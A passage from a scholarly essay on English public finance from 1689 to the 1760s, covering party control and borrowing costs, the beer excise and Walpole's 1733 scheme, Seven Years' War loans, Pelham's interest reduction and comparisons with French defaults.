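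In *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, Cox offers another explanation. He separates the risk that a government will rewrite its promise from the risk that the promise was poor to begin with. Let q be the probability that the government cannot change the terms by itself. Let A be what lenders expect to receive in that case, and B what they expect if it can. A lender who is indifferent to risk will then pay at most

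qA + (1−q)B.

Two invented loans, each promising £100, show why this matters.

| Loan | q | A | B | Most a lender will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bound, tax too small | 0.95 | 60 | 20 | 58.0 |
| Government unbound, tax sufficient | 0.50 | 95 | 20 | 57.5 |

The prices are almost the same, although the first government can hardly cheat and the second has an even chance of being able to. Cox thinks England after 1689 resembled the first government. It reliably paid debts that ranked first and had enough tax behind them, while debts that ranked last or lacked funds piled up. Such a backlog built up twice in twenty-five years, and each time the cost of borrowing rose sharply.

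The distinction is useful, and historians can test it by comparing how different debts fared. But the taxes were too small because Parliament refused to vote long-term ones until it controlled the spending, and lenders who lost money as a result were no better off than if they had lost it for another reason. Anne Murphy, whom Cox quotes, concludes that faith in Parliament's ability to honour its commitments had been "significantly eroded" by 1696.

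### Whigs, Tories and the price of credit

Most members of both Houses were landowners, and land taxes helped pay the interest on the debt, so many members could expect to gain from a default. Stasavage argues that Parliament protected lenders anyway because of the Whig party.

Financiers made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the Commons. They belonged to the Whig party, which also wanted toleration for religious minorities, a Protestant succession and war against France. Whig landowners supported the financiers on debt in return for their support on these other aims. The party had regional whips and could drop disloyal candidates, and more than 85 per cent of all MPs never voted across party lines. When the Whigs held a majority between 1708 and 1710, they raised the land tax, although most of them owned land. The rival Tories disliked the debt, the land tax and the Bank.

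Stasavage then compares borrowing costs with party control. Between 1701 and 1708 the Whigs controlled the Lords but not the Commons. This was enough to defend the Bank's privileges, and interest rates were low. They stayed low while the Whigs controlled both Houses. In 1710 Queen Anne appointed a Tory ministry and the Tories won a landslide in the Commons. Rates rose, and the Bank's shares lost 20 per cent of their value between July and November. The next year the government converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company. The creditors had no choice, unlike the Bank's subscribers. After the Whigs returned in 1715, rates fell sharply.

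He also ran a regression on long-term loans from 1690 to 1730, controlling for the amount borrowed, inflation, lottery prizes and a general downward trend in interest rates. Full Whig control of Parliament was associated with interest rates about two percentage points lower than under full Tory control.

The regression uses few loans, and the drop after 1715 was partly due to the return of peace by then. The rise in 1710 is harder to attribute to war, because the country had already been fighting for eight years. North and Weingast's table of selected loans lists none between 1707 and 1721, so it omits this episode.

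The episode is also evidence against a simple version of the dependence argument, because the state's need for loans did not reassure lenders when the people in charge were hostile to them. The Tory government of 1710 needed loans as badly as the Whigs had, yet lenders trusted it less. Holders of navy debt had good reason for their distrust, since ministers rewrote the terms of that debt even though all the new institutions were in place.

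### Was property already safe?

Gregory Clark tested the broader claim that the Revolution made property in general more secure. Investors who fear confiscation demand higher returns, so if that fear faded after 1688, returns should have fallen. Clark looked at returns on land, houses, tithes, private bonds and other assets held by charities between 1540 and 1837. Cox reports that he found no such fall.

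Cox objects that a greedy king would be unlikely to target charities first, and that Clark should have looked at assets closer to the political struggle, such as rights to build roads or trade overseas. The objection has some force, but North and Weingast wrote about private rights in general, and Cox agrees that the Revolution changed little for land and houses. It did become easier for owners to get Parliament to rearrange property by private Act.

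Returns on English farmland stayed steady even through the Civil War, while rents in Zeeland, in the Netherlands, moved in wartime (Koyama 2026, *Political and Institutional Development in England*). This comparison strengthens Clark's case because data of this kind can evidently reflect danger when landowners feel it.

Hodgson dates secure property much earlier, to the thirteenth century, at least for the wealthy. He notes that the confiscations and defaults usually cited for medieval England all fall between 1290 and 1340, and that they hit Jews and Italian bankers but very few English owners. The problem for many landowners was instead that entails and family settlements obliged them to pass their estates on intact, so they could not easily sell or mortgage them. Hodgson seems right about land, but his argument is weaker for merchants and lenders, who lost bullion and interest under the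 Stuarts.

Hodgson also reverses North and Weingast's order of events, in which secure property made modern finance possible. In his account, the Revolution overturned England's alliances and set it against France, the resulting wars forced the state to build a new financial system, and finance later encouraged owners to borrow against their land. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs detailed evidence.

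War explains why William needed so much money, but not why he had to accept Parliament's terms to get it. Charles II had met the same need by defaulting. Hodgson himself allows that the king became more dependent on Parliament after 1689, which is the point that matters most for the dependence argument.

### What survives

Recent work has shifted further from property towards politics. Koyama uses records of 750 members of Parliament who sat during the crisis of 1679–81, when the Whigs tried to bar James from the throne, to trace how political alliances formed and broke. James fell when his pro-Catholic policies drove away the Tories who had supported the monarchy. Koyama argues that the settlement's main achievement was not so much securing property as producing a stable coalition whose members broadly agreed on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown. He regards the remaining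 differences between Whigs and most Tories as minor, but lenders in 1710 evidently disagreed. Pincus and Robinson also describe a country so divided by party that one pamphleteer thought its people "ready to cut one another's throats".

Owners of land and houses had been fairly safe before the Revolution, so the evidence does not support the claim that it made their property safer. Lenders did not fully trust the government as soon as Parliament was in charge. They lent much more, especially after 1693, but for a generation they charged high rates and watched elections closely.

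The constitutional claim, as Cox states it, has held up best. Pincus and Robinson are right that few of the rules were new, but they also think political practice changed profoundly. Parliament could now stop most of the king's income within about a year and refuse him new loans, and it used both powers to decide how he spent the money. This is strong evidence that depending on others for money constrained the Crown. Whether this dependence also protected property depended on whose property it was and how well its owners were represented among the people the Crown relied on.

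## The excise and who paid it

Who paid the excise matters for the dependence argument, because much of the money that Parliament granted after 1689 came from people who had no part in granting it. A London labourer who bought a pint of porter, a dark beer, in the 1770s paid a little under a halfpenny in tax as part of the price. The brewer handed that money to the government, a Parliament made up mostly of landowners set the rate, and the labourer almost certainly had no vote.

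### From the vat to the Exchequer

Parliament taxed beer at several stages of production. By the 1770s a maltster paid six shillings on each quarter (eight bushels) of malt, and a brewer paid eight shillings a barrel on strong beer and one shilling and fourpence a barrel on weak or "small" beer. Parliament had also taxed hops since 1711. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith estimated that a quarter of malt made between two and a half and three barrels of porter. The tax on a quarter of malt and the porter made from it therefore came to between 26 and 30 shillings, not counting the tax on hops.

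To charge the duty, an officer had to know how much beer was in the brewery and how strong it was. He measured the brewer's vessels so he could later work out the volume of liquid from its depth. The Grub Street Project's online record of *The royal gauger*, a manual for officers, lists methods for measuring cisterns, coppers, coolers, tuns and casks, full or part empty, by pen or sliding rule. The same officers measured soap, candles, tea, leather and paper.

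The excise on strong beer was six times that on small beer, which gave brewers a reason to pass off strong beer as small. Cabinet (2013) describes officers making the rounds of small breweries whose owners were trying to deceive them. The officers recorded each visit in writing. According to Brewer, supervisors followed them unannounced, measured again and compared the results, since an officer might be in league with the brewer. Brewers began measuring too. In his 1760 treatise, William Reddington told them to begin a mash with "twenty-two barrels and one firkin" of boiling water, and the Brewery History Society (2005) attributes such precision mainly to the excise.

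Officers could enter a brewery to inspect it. Under a much later law, the *Inland Revenue Act, 1880*, in the Irish Statute Book, an officer could enter at any time of day or night and could break down a door or a wall if the brewer did not admit him at once. At night, he needed a peace officer with him to break in.

A brewer accused of fraud was tried without a jury. In London, the Commissioners of Excise, who ran the service, tried the case, and the only appeal was to the Commissioners of Appeal. Outside London, local magistrates heard both the case and the appeal. The king appointed them all and could remove them, so brewers and maltsters did not benefit in excise cases from the independence that judges had gained after 1688.

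The brewer paid the duty out of his own funds, usually after a period of credit, and recovered it when he sold the beer. The excise service divided the country into districts called collections, which sent the money to the Exchequer in London. There were 53 collections by 1770, according to Bycroft in *Alcohol and the Fiscal-Military State*.

Excise recruits had to pass an examination, and the service promoted on merit and paid pensions. Brewer counted about 1,200 full-time excise staff in 1690 and about 4,900 in the early 1780s. Excisemen made up a third of all government officials by 1725, and by 1783 Britain had more customs and excise men than Anglican clergymen.

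### Why lenders liked the excise

Holders of funded debt cared how reliably the taxes behind it came in. Internal duties, mainly excises, grew 19.5-fold between 1685 and 1785, while customs grew 5.5-fold, according to O'Brien (2005) in *Fiscal and Financial Preconditions for the Rise of British Naval Hegemony 1485-1815*. He thinks smuggling and a badly paid customs service explain part of the gap.

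The excise also held up better than customs in wartime, when the government most needed to borrow. According to yearly figures compiled by Dal Bó and colleagues, customs receipts fell by a quarter between 1738, the last full year of peace, and 1746, as war disrupted shipping. Excise receipts rose slightly over the same period, from £2.66 million to £2.70 million, as people went on buying beer.

The excise was less steady in its first years as security for the debt. In the early 1690s Parliament doubled and then tripled the duty on beer and ale. Cardinale and Coffman's *Economic interdependencies and political conflict* shows from the excise records that large brewers' output of strong beer dropped sharply. Total excise receipts fell by a third between 1692 and 1695. Parliament then spread the burden across more trades by taxing malt from 1697 and hops from 1711, along with candles, hides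 and paper. Even with this wider tax base, receipts fell by about an eighth between 1754 and 1757.

Pledging a tax to lenders weakened Parliament's hold over William III, which depended on taxes that expired. An excise that paid interest on a permanent debt could not expire without a default. Members could still refuse new taxes and the yearly grants for the army and navy, but they could not easily repeal an old excise, because doing so would have hurt lenders, who were property holders themselves.

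### The crisis of 1733

By the 1730s people in England had grown used to paying excise on beer. Scots were less willing, and a malt tax provoked violence in Scotland in 1725, partly because Scots thought it broke the terms of their union with England. In 1733 Sir Robert Walpole, the king's chief minister, proposed to extend the excise to wine and tobacco, which until then had been subject to customs duties. He wanted the extra revenue to keep the land tax at one shilling in the pound, a rate that could rise to four in wartime.

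He explained the plan for tobacco to the Commons on 14 March, in a speech printed in British History Online's *The History and Proceedings of the House of Commons*. Importers owed 6⅓ pence a pound when the tobacco landed and could claim the duty back if they exported it. Fraud was common, and merchants bribed officers to record too low a weight on arrival and too high a weight on departure. One bankrupt merchant, Midford, had pasted a slip of paper over the false weights in his ledger and recovered nearly twice the duty he had paid.

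Under Walpole's plan an importer would store his tobacco in a warehouse with two locks, one for him and one for an excise officer. If he exported it, he would owe nothing. If he sold it at home, he would pay three farthings a pound in customs, and the officer would collect another fourpence in excise when it left the warehouse. The total, 4¾ pence, would have been lower than the existing duty. Walpole expected to gain £200,000 to £300,000 a year by stopping the frauds.

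Micajah Perry, a tobacco merchant who sat for London, replied that if Walpole's figures were right, the smuggled tobacco alone would exceed the whole crop. He also doubted that a new system would make officers more honest. But opponents objected mainly to the powers that came with an excise. Sir John Barnard, another London member, warned that any argument for putting tobacco under the excise laws would apply to every other good. Sir Paul Methuen said that people already subject to those laws had lost part of their liberty. Walpole offered to let judges hear all excise appeals, including those of brewers, but this did not satisfy his critics.

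Merchants, traders and gentry across England sent their members of Parliament written instructions to vote against any extension of the excise, which a publisher collected in a sixpenny pamphlet. Walpole had a comfortable majority in mid-March, but it shrank after Easter, and he withdrew the bill on 11 April. Crowds in London burned him and the queen in effigy. He kept his post, but his supporters struggled at the next year's election, when his opponents circulated lists of how members had voted.

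Some of the opposition was self-interested, since importers who cheated the customs stood to lose. But many of the shopkeepers who protested sold neither wine nor tobacco and had nothing to fear from the bill. It is harder to explain why many landowners opposed a plan meant to lower their own taxes. They had to face voters, and Cardinale and Coffman suggest that they also doubted Walpole's claim that such heavy duties would leave trade unharmed. Excise on beer was less than a fifth of its retail price, while critics said the new duties would double what dealers paid for wine and tobacco.

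The crisis shows that consent to a tax could require more than a majority in the Commons. Walpole had the votes in March but lost them because traders and voters put pressure on members. Property holders could also object to how a tax was collected, even when its rate was falling. A merchant saw a threat to his property in an officer with a key to his warehouse and a court that belonged to the tax office, whatever duty he paid.

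The victory over Walpole's excise plan protected only some traders, and only for a time. Tea had been under the excise since 1724, and tea dealers asked Parliament for relief in February 1734, according to the record of the next session on British History Online. Parliament added new excises on foreign goods in the 1750s, and in the 1780s William Pitt the Younger moved the collection of duties on wine and tobacco to the excise, as Walpole had tried to do fifty years earlier.

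### Beer or tea

Brewer counts the whole excise as a tax on home production, although it also covered tea, foreign spirits and eventually wine and tobacco. Dal Bó and colleagues instead classified the excise good by good. They treated anything that might have come from home or abroad, such as salt or hides, as home-produced, so their estimates for trade are deliberately low. The table uses their figures to compare the two methods for four years.

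| Year | Excise (£000) | Customs (£000) | Share from trade, older method | Share from trade, good by good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1720 | 2,169 | 1,593 | 42% | 37% |
| 1750 | 3,153 | 1,592 | 34% | 40% |
| 1780 | 6,059 | 2,384 | 28% | 41% |
| 1800 | 10,869 | 6,763 | 38% | 57% |

The table leaves out the land tax and other direct taxes, which brought in 22 per cent of all tax revenue in 1788–92.

The rebuilt figures show trade's share rising from around 40 per cent early in the century to over half by about 1800, instead of falling to about 30 per cent. Tea and foreign spirits were the largest traded goods under the excise, and sugar brought in about a third of the customs. People who were used to these goods kept buying them when the price rose, so the goods were as useful to the Treasury as beer.

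But the change came late. Trade's share was much the same in 1780 as in 1750, and home-produced goods supplied more than half of the growth in revenue between 1720 and 1780. Over the next twenty years, traded goods supplied about 70 per cent of the growth. Brewer's account of a state built on domestic taxes therefore fits most of the eighteenth century reasonably well, though he understated trade's contribution. It fits the wars against revolutionary France and Napoleon much less well.

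Dal Bó and colleagues also read every tax bill that Parliament passed between 1689 and 1714. About 80 per cent mentioned war, defence or the colonies, and 43 per cent did so and also taxed traded goods. An Act of 1689, for example, taxed imports and exports to pay for the war against the French king and for the "reduceing of Ireland". The bills are good evidence that war drove the growth of taxation in those years, but weaker evidence of where the money went, because members had good reason to mention a war when they asked the country to pay more.

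### Who paid, who bore the cost and who could refuse

Brewers paid the tax on beer, but they could pass it on by charging drinkers more or by paying less for malt, which pushed down the price of barley. Otherwise they had to accept a smaller profit. Writers at the time disagreed about who bore the tax. One of them, Richard Stockton, had made a fortune in the 1670s by betting on how new beer duties would affect corn prices, so farmers and landowners must sometimes have borne part of the cost. Smith thought drinkers paid in the end, because maltsters and brewers raised their prices and the duties had never lowered the price of barley. Both views could be right if grain prices fell at first and recovered later.

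Smith also thought poorer drinkers paid more than their share. Most rich country families brewed their own beer, and beer brewed for private use was exempt from excise. Their strong beer cost them at least nine or ten shillings a barrel less than a labourer paid for the same beer. Smith proposed to abolish the duty on beer and triple the tax on malt, which home brewers also used. He calculated that this would raise about £280,000 a year more and make beer cheaper for most people. He suspected the change had not been made because the rich families who would have lost by it did not want it. Pitt later tried to tax private brewing and failed.

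In *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State* (2007), O'Brien gives a different picture for the wars of 1793–1815. He divides the extra taxes of those years between rich and poor according to who contemporaries believed paid them, and concludes that up to 60 per cent probably came from the affluent. Pitt had told Parliament in 1795 that in a war to protect property, "property should bear the burden".

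This estimate depends heavily on the income tax, which Parliament first imposed in 1799. It supplied £156 million of the £542 million that O'Brien counts. He also assigns to the affluent all the extra tax on tobacco and nearly three-quarters of that on malt and British spirits, shares that seem high. If the poor had paid all the extra tax on those three goods, the affluent would have supplied only a little over a third of the extra revenue from taxes other than the income tax. His method therefore gives little reason to think that the rich bore most of the burden before 1799. O'Brien calls the tax system as a whole regressive, meaning that it took a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and he doubts that the top tenth of earners ever paid in proportion to what they had at stake.

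The excise is a problem for the dependence argument, which implies that the state should have respected the rights of beer drinkers because it needed their money. Most of them had no vote. They could drink less, buy smuggled spirits or riot, but they could not bargain with the state. Many may not have known how much tax they were paying. Smith observed that a buyer soon confuses such a tax with the price and "almost forgets that he pays any tax". If people do not notice a tax, the state may depend heavily on their money without having to offer them anything in return.

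The producers and importers who handed over the excise did better. Many industries that paid it were also protected from foreign competition, and goods sold abroad were exempt. Ironmasters campaigned successfully against a proposed excise on iron, and importers defeated Walpole's excise scheme. These groups were small, organised and easy for ministers to find, and the government needed their cooperation to collect any excise.

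Parliament had the strongest position because it could refuse a tax altogether. A king who seized its members' land risked losing the excise that drinkers paid as well as the landowners' own taxes. In the simple model of the ruler's choice, L therefore includes every tax that owners could vote to stop, whoever bore the cost. The dependence argument still holds if it is about who controls the money rather than who pays it. It explains why landowners in Parliament were safe, but it gives no reason to think that labourers were protected too.

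Members used this control when a tax fell on themselves. Landowners, farmers and holders of public debt paid over 70 per cent of the income tax. Parliament abolished it in 1802, during a brief peace, brought it back when the war resumed, and abolished it again in 1816 against the wishes of the Cabinet. The excise remained, and much of it paid interest to people who had lent the government money for the war.

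## Borrowing for the Seven Years' War

In 1760 Parliament raised the malt duty by almost half and pledged the proceeds to the lenders of a new £8 million government loan. Because malt is used to brew beer, beer drinkers would keep paying the interest long after the army and navy had spent the money. Britain was then fighting the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) alongside Prussia, against France and its allies. The war was fought in Europe, North America, the West Indies and India.

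### What the war cost

Eloranta and Land, in *Hollow Victory?*, put the cost of the Seven Years' War at £161 million, compared with £96 million for the War of the Austrian Succession a decade earlier. They think the increase came mainly from North America, where William Pitt the Elder, who directed strategy, sent large numbers of regular troops and promised to repay the colonies what they spent. Brewer's figures, which they reproduce, show how far taxes fell short of spending (all in £ million).

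| War | Average spending a year | Average tax revenue a year | Debt at start | Debt at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Succession, 1739–48 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 46.9 | 76.1 |
| Seven Years' War, 1756–63 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 74.6 | 132.6 |
| American Independence, 1775–84 | 20.3 | 12.2 | 127.3 | 242.9 |

Government spending of £18 million a year for eight years comes to £144 million, so the estimate of £161 million for the war alone may be too high. The debt grew by £58 million, or 40 per cent of that spending. The gap between spending and taxes was larger, about £75 million or 52 per cent, perhaps partly because the government had not settled all its bills by the end of the war. Borrowing paid for between two-fifths and about half of what the government spent. It paid for a larger share of the extra cost of the war, because taxes also had to cover civil government and the interest on older debts.

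A debt of £132.6 million at about 3.5 per cent interest costs £4.6 million a year. That was more than half of average annual tax revenue during the war, and a little under half of the roughly £10 million a year the government collected afterwards.

### One loan from start to finish

*Crowding in during the Seven Years' War* (Palma and Sissoko 2024) describes how Henry Legge, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, insisted on a nominal rate of 3 per cent for the loan of 1759, when lenders wanted more. He also brought in more financiers than usual. Even with lottery prizes added, he had to sell the stock at a discount, and the loan drained money from the London market. For 1760 the government expected to need £15.5 million, nearly twice what Parliament had voted for 1757. After the trouble with Legge's loan, the Duke of Newcastle, who ran the Treasury, negotiated the new one himself in private with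 a closed group of financiers and agreed to pay 4 per cent.

He also offered subscribers lottery tickets, priced at £3 each. More than four tickets in five won nothing, and the top prize was £10,000 in government annuities. Velde (2018), in *Lottery Loans in the Eighteenth Century*, finds that such tickets nearly always sold on the market for more than their prizes were worth on average. They were therefore a cheap way to make a loan more attractive, since subscribers could sell them for more than the prizes cost the government.

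By this time subscribers could sign up for a loan at the Bank of England as soon as the Commons had passed a resolution approving it, without waiting for the Act. They usually paid a tenth of the money at once and the rest in instalments over the year.

*An Act for granting to His Majesty several Duties upon Malt*, from the session that opened in November 1759, then authorised the £8 million and gave lenders security by charging the annuities and lottery prizes on the new duties. It also contained measures against fraud in the gauging of malt, which lenders had reason to welcome because their interest now depended on how accurately excise officers measured grain.

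The tax did not have to be large, because the government never promised to repay the £8 million by a particular date and only had to pay the interest, which at 4 per cent came to £320,000 a year. The old malt duty had brought in about £750,000, judging by what the Bank regularly advanced on it. An increase of almost half would yield up to £375,000, enough to cover the annuities, provided that people went on drinking as much beer.

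Few of the financiers meant to keep all the stock they had subscribed for. They could sell their certificates, known as scrip, before they had finished paying for them. A subscriber who had paid £10 towards £100 of stock could make 20 per cent on that £10 by selling after the price rose by £2, but would lose 20 per cent if it fell by £2. Subscribers thus took the early risk, then sold the stock to people who wanted a steady income.

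The best-known stock of this kind was the consol, short for consolidated annuity. In the early 1750s the Treasury had merged several older debts into a single stock that paid 3 per cent. The owner of £100 of consols received £3 a year indefinitely, although the government could buy him out for £100 after giving notice. If he wanted his money sooner, he had to sell his stock to another investor. The government could therefore fund a war with money that individual lenders needed back within a year or two, because other investors would buy their stock.

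On the Treasury's orders, the Exchequer paid the subscribers' money to the paymaster of the forces and the treasurer of the navy. The paymaster sent it on to regiments and to armies abroad, while the treasurer paid sailors' wages and suppliers. Merchants who sold the navy timber or salt beef often received navy or victualling bills, which promised payment later and which they could sell at a discount. Often no particular tax secured these bills. When too many piled up, the Treasury could convert them into long-term stock, so the government might still be paying interest on supplies years after the navy had used them.

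### Who the lenders were

Velde's best list of lenders comes from two lottery loans of 1711 and 1712, for which officials registered everyone who claimed a prize. Nearly half the claimants lived in the City of London, another third lived close by, and fewer than 2 per cent lived abroad. About 9 per cent were women, and most of the men were merchants, shopkeepers, gentlemen or esquires. Some claimants may have bought their tickets after the draw, so the register does not show exactly who had subscribed.

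Foreign lenders mattered much more by the Seven Years' War. Palma and Sissoko cite an estimate that foreigners held about 15 per cent of the long-term debt, and Dutch investors bought consols in Amsterdam throughout the war. These investors had no vote in Britain, but they owned the same stock as British investors and could sell it to them. This probably protected the Dutch, because the government could hardly stop paying foreigners without frightening its own subjects.

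The lenders who claimed prizes included 24 members of Parliament in 1711 and 45 in 1712. Among claimants whose votes in City elections Velde could trace, 47 per cent had voted Tory and 44 per cent Whig. These investors did not belong overwhelmingly to one party, though the evidence covers only a few hundred votes in London. The Whig coalition may well still have protected lenders, as Stasavage argues.

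Samson Gideon, a Jewish financier, had influence without a seat in Parliament. Newcastle often consulted him and wrote, "He is always good at expedients." According to Browning's *The Duke of Newcastle and the Financing of the Seven Years' War* (1971), the government rewarded Gideon in 1759 by making his thirteen-year-old son a baronet.

### Refusing to lend, and selling

The Bank of England was the lender best able to refuse the government a loan. Each year it lent money against the land and malt taxes before the government had collected them, and it was strict about security. In 1752 and 1755 it lent only on condition that an Act of Parliament guaranteed repayment from the Sinking Fund, which held surplus tax revenue. In 1754 its directors edited the Treasury's draft of a bill that affected one of the Bank's loans.

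Early in 1760 the Bank stopped lending. It had lost £2 million in gold in 1758, and the loan of 1759 had left the London market short of money. In February the Treasury threatened to ask Parliament to let the navy pay its suppliers in bills that every tax office would accept as cash. The Bank could avoid this by lending £2 million. The directors approved the loan but insisted they had told the Treasury only that they would "acquiesce".

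The Bank's refusal had little force because the government could replace the Bank's money with its own paper. The Treasury had thus reduced L, which is what owners can withhold in the simple model of the ruler's choice. Later that year the Bank lent £678,000 on the government's promise to pay alone. It also took on £2.5 million of Exchequer bills, a form of short-term government debt, without the private subscribers who had previously shared the risk.

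Smaller creditors could not refuse in this way, but they could sell. A sale did not take any money from the Treasury directly, since the buyer simply collected the interest instead. It lowered the price, however, and so raised the return on the stock:

yield = yearly interest ÷ price.

A consol paying £3 yields 3 per cent at a price of £100 and 4 per cent at £75. Nobody would accept 3 per cent on a new loan if old stock offered 4. Newcastle was worried enough to authorise efforts to support the price of old stock. In 1761 and again in 1762, the government had to issue £12 million of stock to raise about £9.6 million, and the 1762 loan cost it 4.8 per cent. Lenders could thus make the war more expensive, but they did not stop it.

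### How the government changed the terms of old debt

Governments also tried to lower the interest on their existing debts. The hardest debts to change were annuities that Parliament had promised to pay for a fixed number of years and had no right to redeem early. When interest rates fell in the 1710s, these annuities became more valuable to their owners, and the government could not refinance them.

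In 1720 ministers let the South Sea Company, a trading company that already held much of the public debt, offer annuitants its own shares in exchange. The Company would then collect a lower, redeemable payment from the government. Its directors drove up the share price with false reports and dividends they could not afford, and owners of about 80 per cent of the annuities agreed to the exchange. The price then collapsed. Parliament confiscated much of the directors' property but did not restore the annuitants' old contracts. From 1727 the government saved about £340,000 a year on its debts to the Company and on the debts the Bank had bought from it.

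Annuitants could refuse the exchange and keep their payments, so it was not a default in the ordinary sense. But many who accepted had relied on a fraudulent price, and the government kept the benefit. Their consent deserves much less weight than it would in an honest sale.

Most later debt was redeemable, so the government could change the terms more simply, by offering to repay it. In 1737 Sir John Barnard, the London MP who had opposed Walpole's excise, proposed cutting the interest on 4 per cent stock to 3 per cent. The Commons supported his first motion by 222 votes to 157, but Walpole then turned the House against the bill, which lost by 249 to 134. Its opponents spoke of widows and orphans who lived on the interest, and of the damage to London if investors had to move somewhere cheaper.

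Henry Pelham, Newcastle's brother and the chief minister at the time, tried again to lower the interest on the debt in 1749, when the government owed £57.7 million at 4 per cent. Landowners, who paid heavy taxes to service the debt, supported him. Creditors had until the end of February 1750 to accept lower interest or be repaid at face value. At first, none of the three great companies (the Bank, the South Sea Company and the East India Company) accepted. The scheme was close to failure until the Bank's shareholders agreed after private persuasion, and the other two companies followed.

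| Creditors' response | Stock (£ million) | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the deadline | 38.8 | 4% until December 1750, 3.5% until December 1757, then 3% |
| Accepted later | 15.6 | For most, the same, but 3% from December 1755 |
| Did not accept | 3.3 | Repayment in full |

The offer was better for creditors than it looked, because existing 3 per cent stock cost £101 for every £100 of face value, and a creditor who took repayment and bought it would have earned less than 3 per cent. On each £100 of stock, a creditor who accepted on time received £1 more than 3 per cent interest would have paid in the first year and ten shillings more in each of the next seven, or £4.50 in all. The government eventually saved about £544,000 a year.

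Pelham's reduction differed from default because a creditor who refused got all his capital back, and the contract had never promised him 4 per cent for ever. The government could not have repaid £57.7 million at once, so its threat to repay would have failed if all the creditors had held out together. But they had to decide separately, and they gave way, partly because Pelham gave worse terms to those who hesitated.

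Palma and Sissoko see the episode as evidence that Parliament considered itself, like the king, bound by contract law. Parliament did respect the contract, but doing so required very little sacrifice once the creditors had agreed. Continued refusal by the companies would have been a stricter test.

Lenders seem to have had the interest reduction of 1749 in mind when they negotiated the war loans. A 4 per cent stock sold at face value would lose its extra interest as soon as peace allowed the government to borrow at 3 per cent. A 3 per cent stock bought for £80 was safer, because the government would have to pay £100 to redeem it. Buyers of such stock in the later war loans also received a 1 per cent annuity that the government could not redeem for 99 years.

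### France in the same war

The French Crown borrowed less directly. It sold annuities through the city government of Paris, many of which lasted for the buyer's lifetime, and pressed people who had bought public offices to lend. The clergy and some provincial assemblies borrowed on its behalf. For ready cash it depended on the financiers who collected its taxes and issued short-term bills against expected revenue.

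In October 1759 the finance minister, Étienne de Silhouette, suspended payment on many of these bills for a year, along with repayment of capital on other debts. The king sent silver plate to the mint to be coined and encouraged his subjects to do the same. The British government ran short of cash the same winter, and Newcastle's dispute with the Bank came only four months after Silhouette's suspension. But Newcastle could offer the Bank the land tax and the Sinking Fund as security, while Silhouette had stopped paying people who already held claims on French taxes.

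France defaulted again in 1770, seven years after the war ended. The abbé Terray, who had just taken over the finances, cut the interest on some annuities and once more suspended payment on tax collectors' bills. He also changed the tontines, annuities in which survivors inherited the payments of members who died, so that the Crown kept those payments instead. Unlike Pelham, Terray did not offer creditors their capital back if they objected.

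French lenders charged for this risk. Eloranta and Land's figures for 1788 allow a rough comparison. French debt was 65 per cent of annual output and cost 4.4 per cent of output to service, which implies an interest rate of about 6.8 per cent. British debt was 182 per cent of output and cost 6 per cent of output, which implies a rate of about 3.3 per cent. The true gap in interest rates was smaller, because payments on a life annuity include some return of capital. Even so, relative to output, Britain carried nearly three times as much debt as France for a yearly cost only about a third higher.

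Britain's greater ability to tax explains some of the difference. France's economy was about twice the size of Britain's, but the Crown's revenue in the mid-1750s was about 250 million livres (£11 million). Britain collected £8.6 million a year during the war, a considerably larger share of its output. The Royal Navy also helped by protecting British trade while French overseas trade collapsed. Defeat may therefore explain the suspension of 1759, but it is a poor explanation for a peacetime default.

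The French economy was large, which suggests that the Crown's difficulty lay in getting people to pay. Its high courts, the parlements, could delay new taxes by refusing to register them, and they opposed several during the war. But they could not grant a tax and pledge it to lenders in the same Act, as the British Parliament did in 1760. The provincial assemblies of Burgundy and Languedoc, which managed their own taxes, could generally borrow for the king more cheaply than he could borrow for himself. The king received the money in both cases, so this is fairly strong evidence that lenders cared about who controlled the tax as well as how much it raised.

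A national assembly might not have protected French creditors. Stasavage argues that they would have had too few seats, and he points to a 1715 proposal to limit the king's power that was meant to make repudiating the debt easier. French creditors lacked the allies that British lenders had among the Whigs, so they might have faced an assembly of landowners ready to default on the debt to lower their own taxes.

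### Hume's warning

The philosopher David Hume thought Britain's creditors were too well protected. In his 1752 essay "Of Public Credit", he warned that "either the nation must destroy public credit, or public credit will destroy the nation". He imagined a future emergency in which taxes could rise no further and the only money left was set aside for interest on the debt. Seizing that money, which Hume called the natural death of public credit, would ruin thousands of creditors to save millions of people.

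Hume was more afraid that Parliament would honor the debt than that it would default. Most members were landowners, but they had close ties to the people who owned the debt, and he thought they might go on paying interest until the country could no longer defend itself and a foreign power conquered it. He accepted much of the dependence argument about lenders' influence, but he regarded that influence as a danger.

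Neither disaster happened. Governments repaid little between wars, and the debt rose from £132.6 million in 1763 to £242.9 million in 1784. It was still £228 million in 1793, according to Econlib's *The History of the English Debt*, and it grew far larger during the Napoleonic Wars. Britain went on paying interest and won those wars. Hume had underestimated how much more Parliament could raise in taxes, and how cheaply it could borrow as long as lenders expected it to raise those taxes.

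Private business did not run short of credit for long either. The Bank of England lent its private customers less than £500,000 on average in 1751–55 and more than five times as much in 1766–70. Palma and Sissoko find that war borrowing squeezed private lending in 1759 and 1760, but they conclude that it helped to build a money market that also benefited private firms. Their evidence comes mainly from one bank, so it cannot show what investment would have been without the war.

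Creditors did suffer one loss that resembled a mild default. From 1797 to 1821 the Bank did not exchange its notes for gold on demand, and for part of that time the government paid interest in notes that had lost some of their value.

The debt also did political damage. After 1763 ministers tried to make the American colonists pay part of the cost of defending the empire, and Eloranta and Land argue that this pressure helped cause the American Revolution. Parliament had kept its promises to bondholders in London and Amsterdam, and it sought some of the money from colonists who had no representatives in Parliament. Resentment over taxation without consent mattered at least as much as the sums involved.

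## Whose property the British state protected

Parliament paid its bondholders on time, but it rewrote landowners' rights thousands of times. Bogart and Richardson (2010), in *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain*, find that more than half of the acts Parliament passed between 1700 and 1830 reorganised rights to land and resources. Landowners dominated both Houses and could refuse the government taxes, so the dependence argument implies that their property should have been the safest in the country.

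### How a private act worked

Each of these acts applied to a single family, road or village, and historians often call them private acts. Some landowners needed one to deal with their own land. At the peak, between a quarter and three-quarters of English land was under family settlements, which kept estates intact and usually ruled out sales, mortgages and long leases. George Forster Tuffnell held land in Islington in 1766, when London was spreading towards it, but the will that left him the land barred him from granting building leases. Parliament passed an estate act that let him grant them for 99 years.

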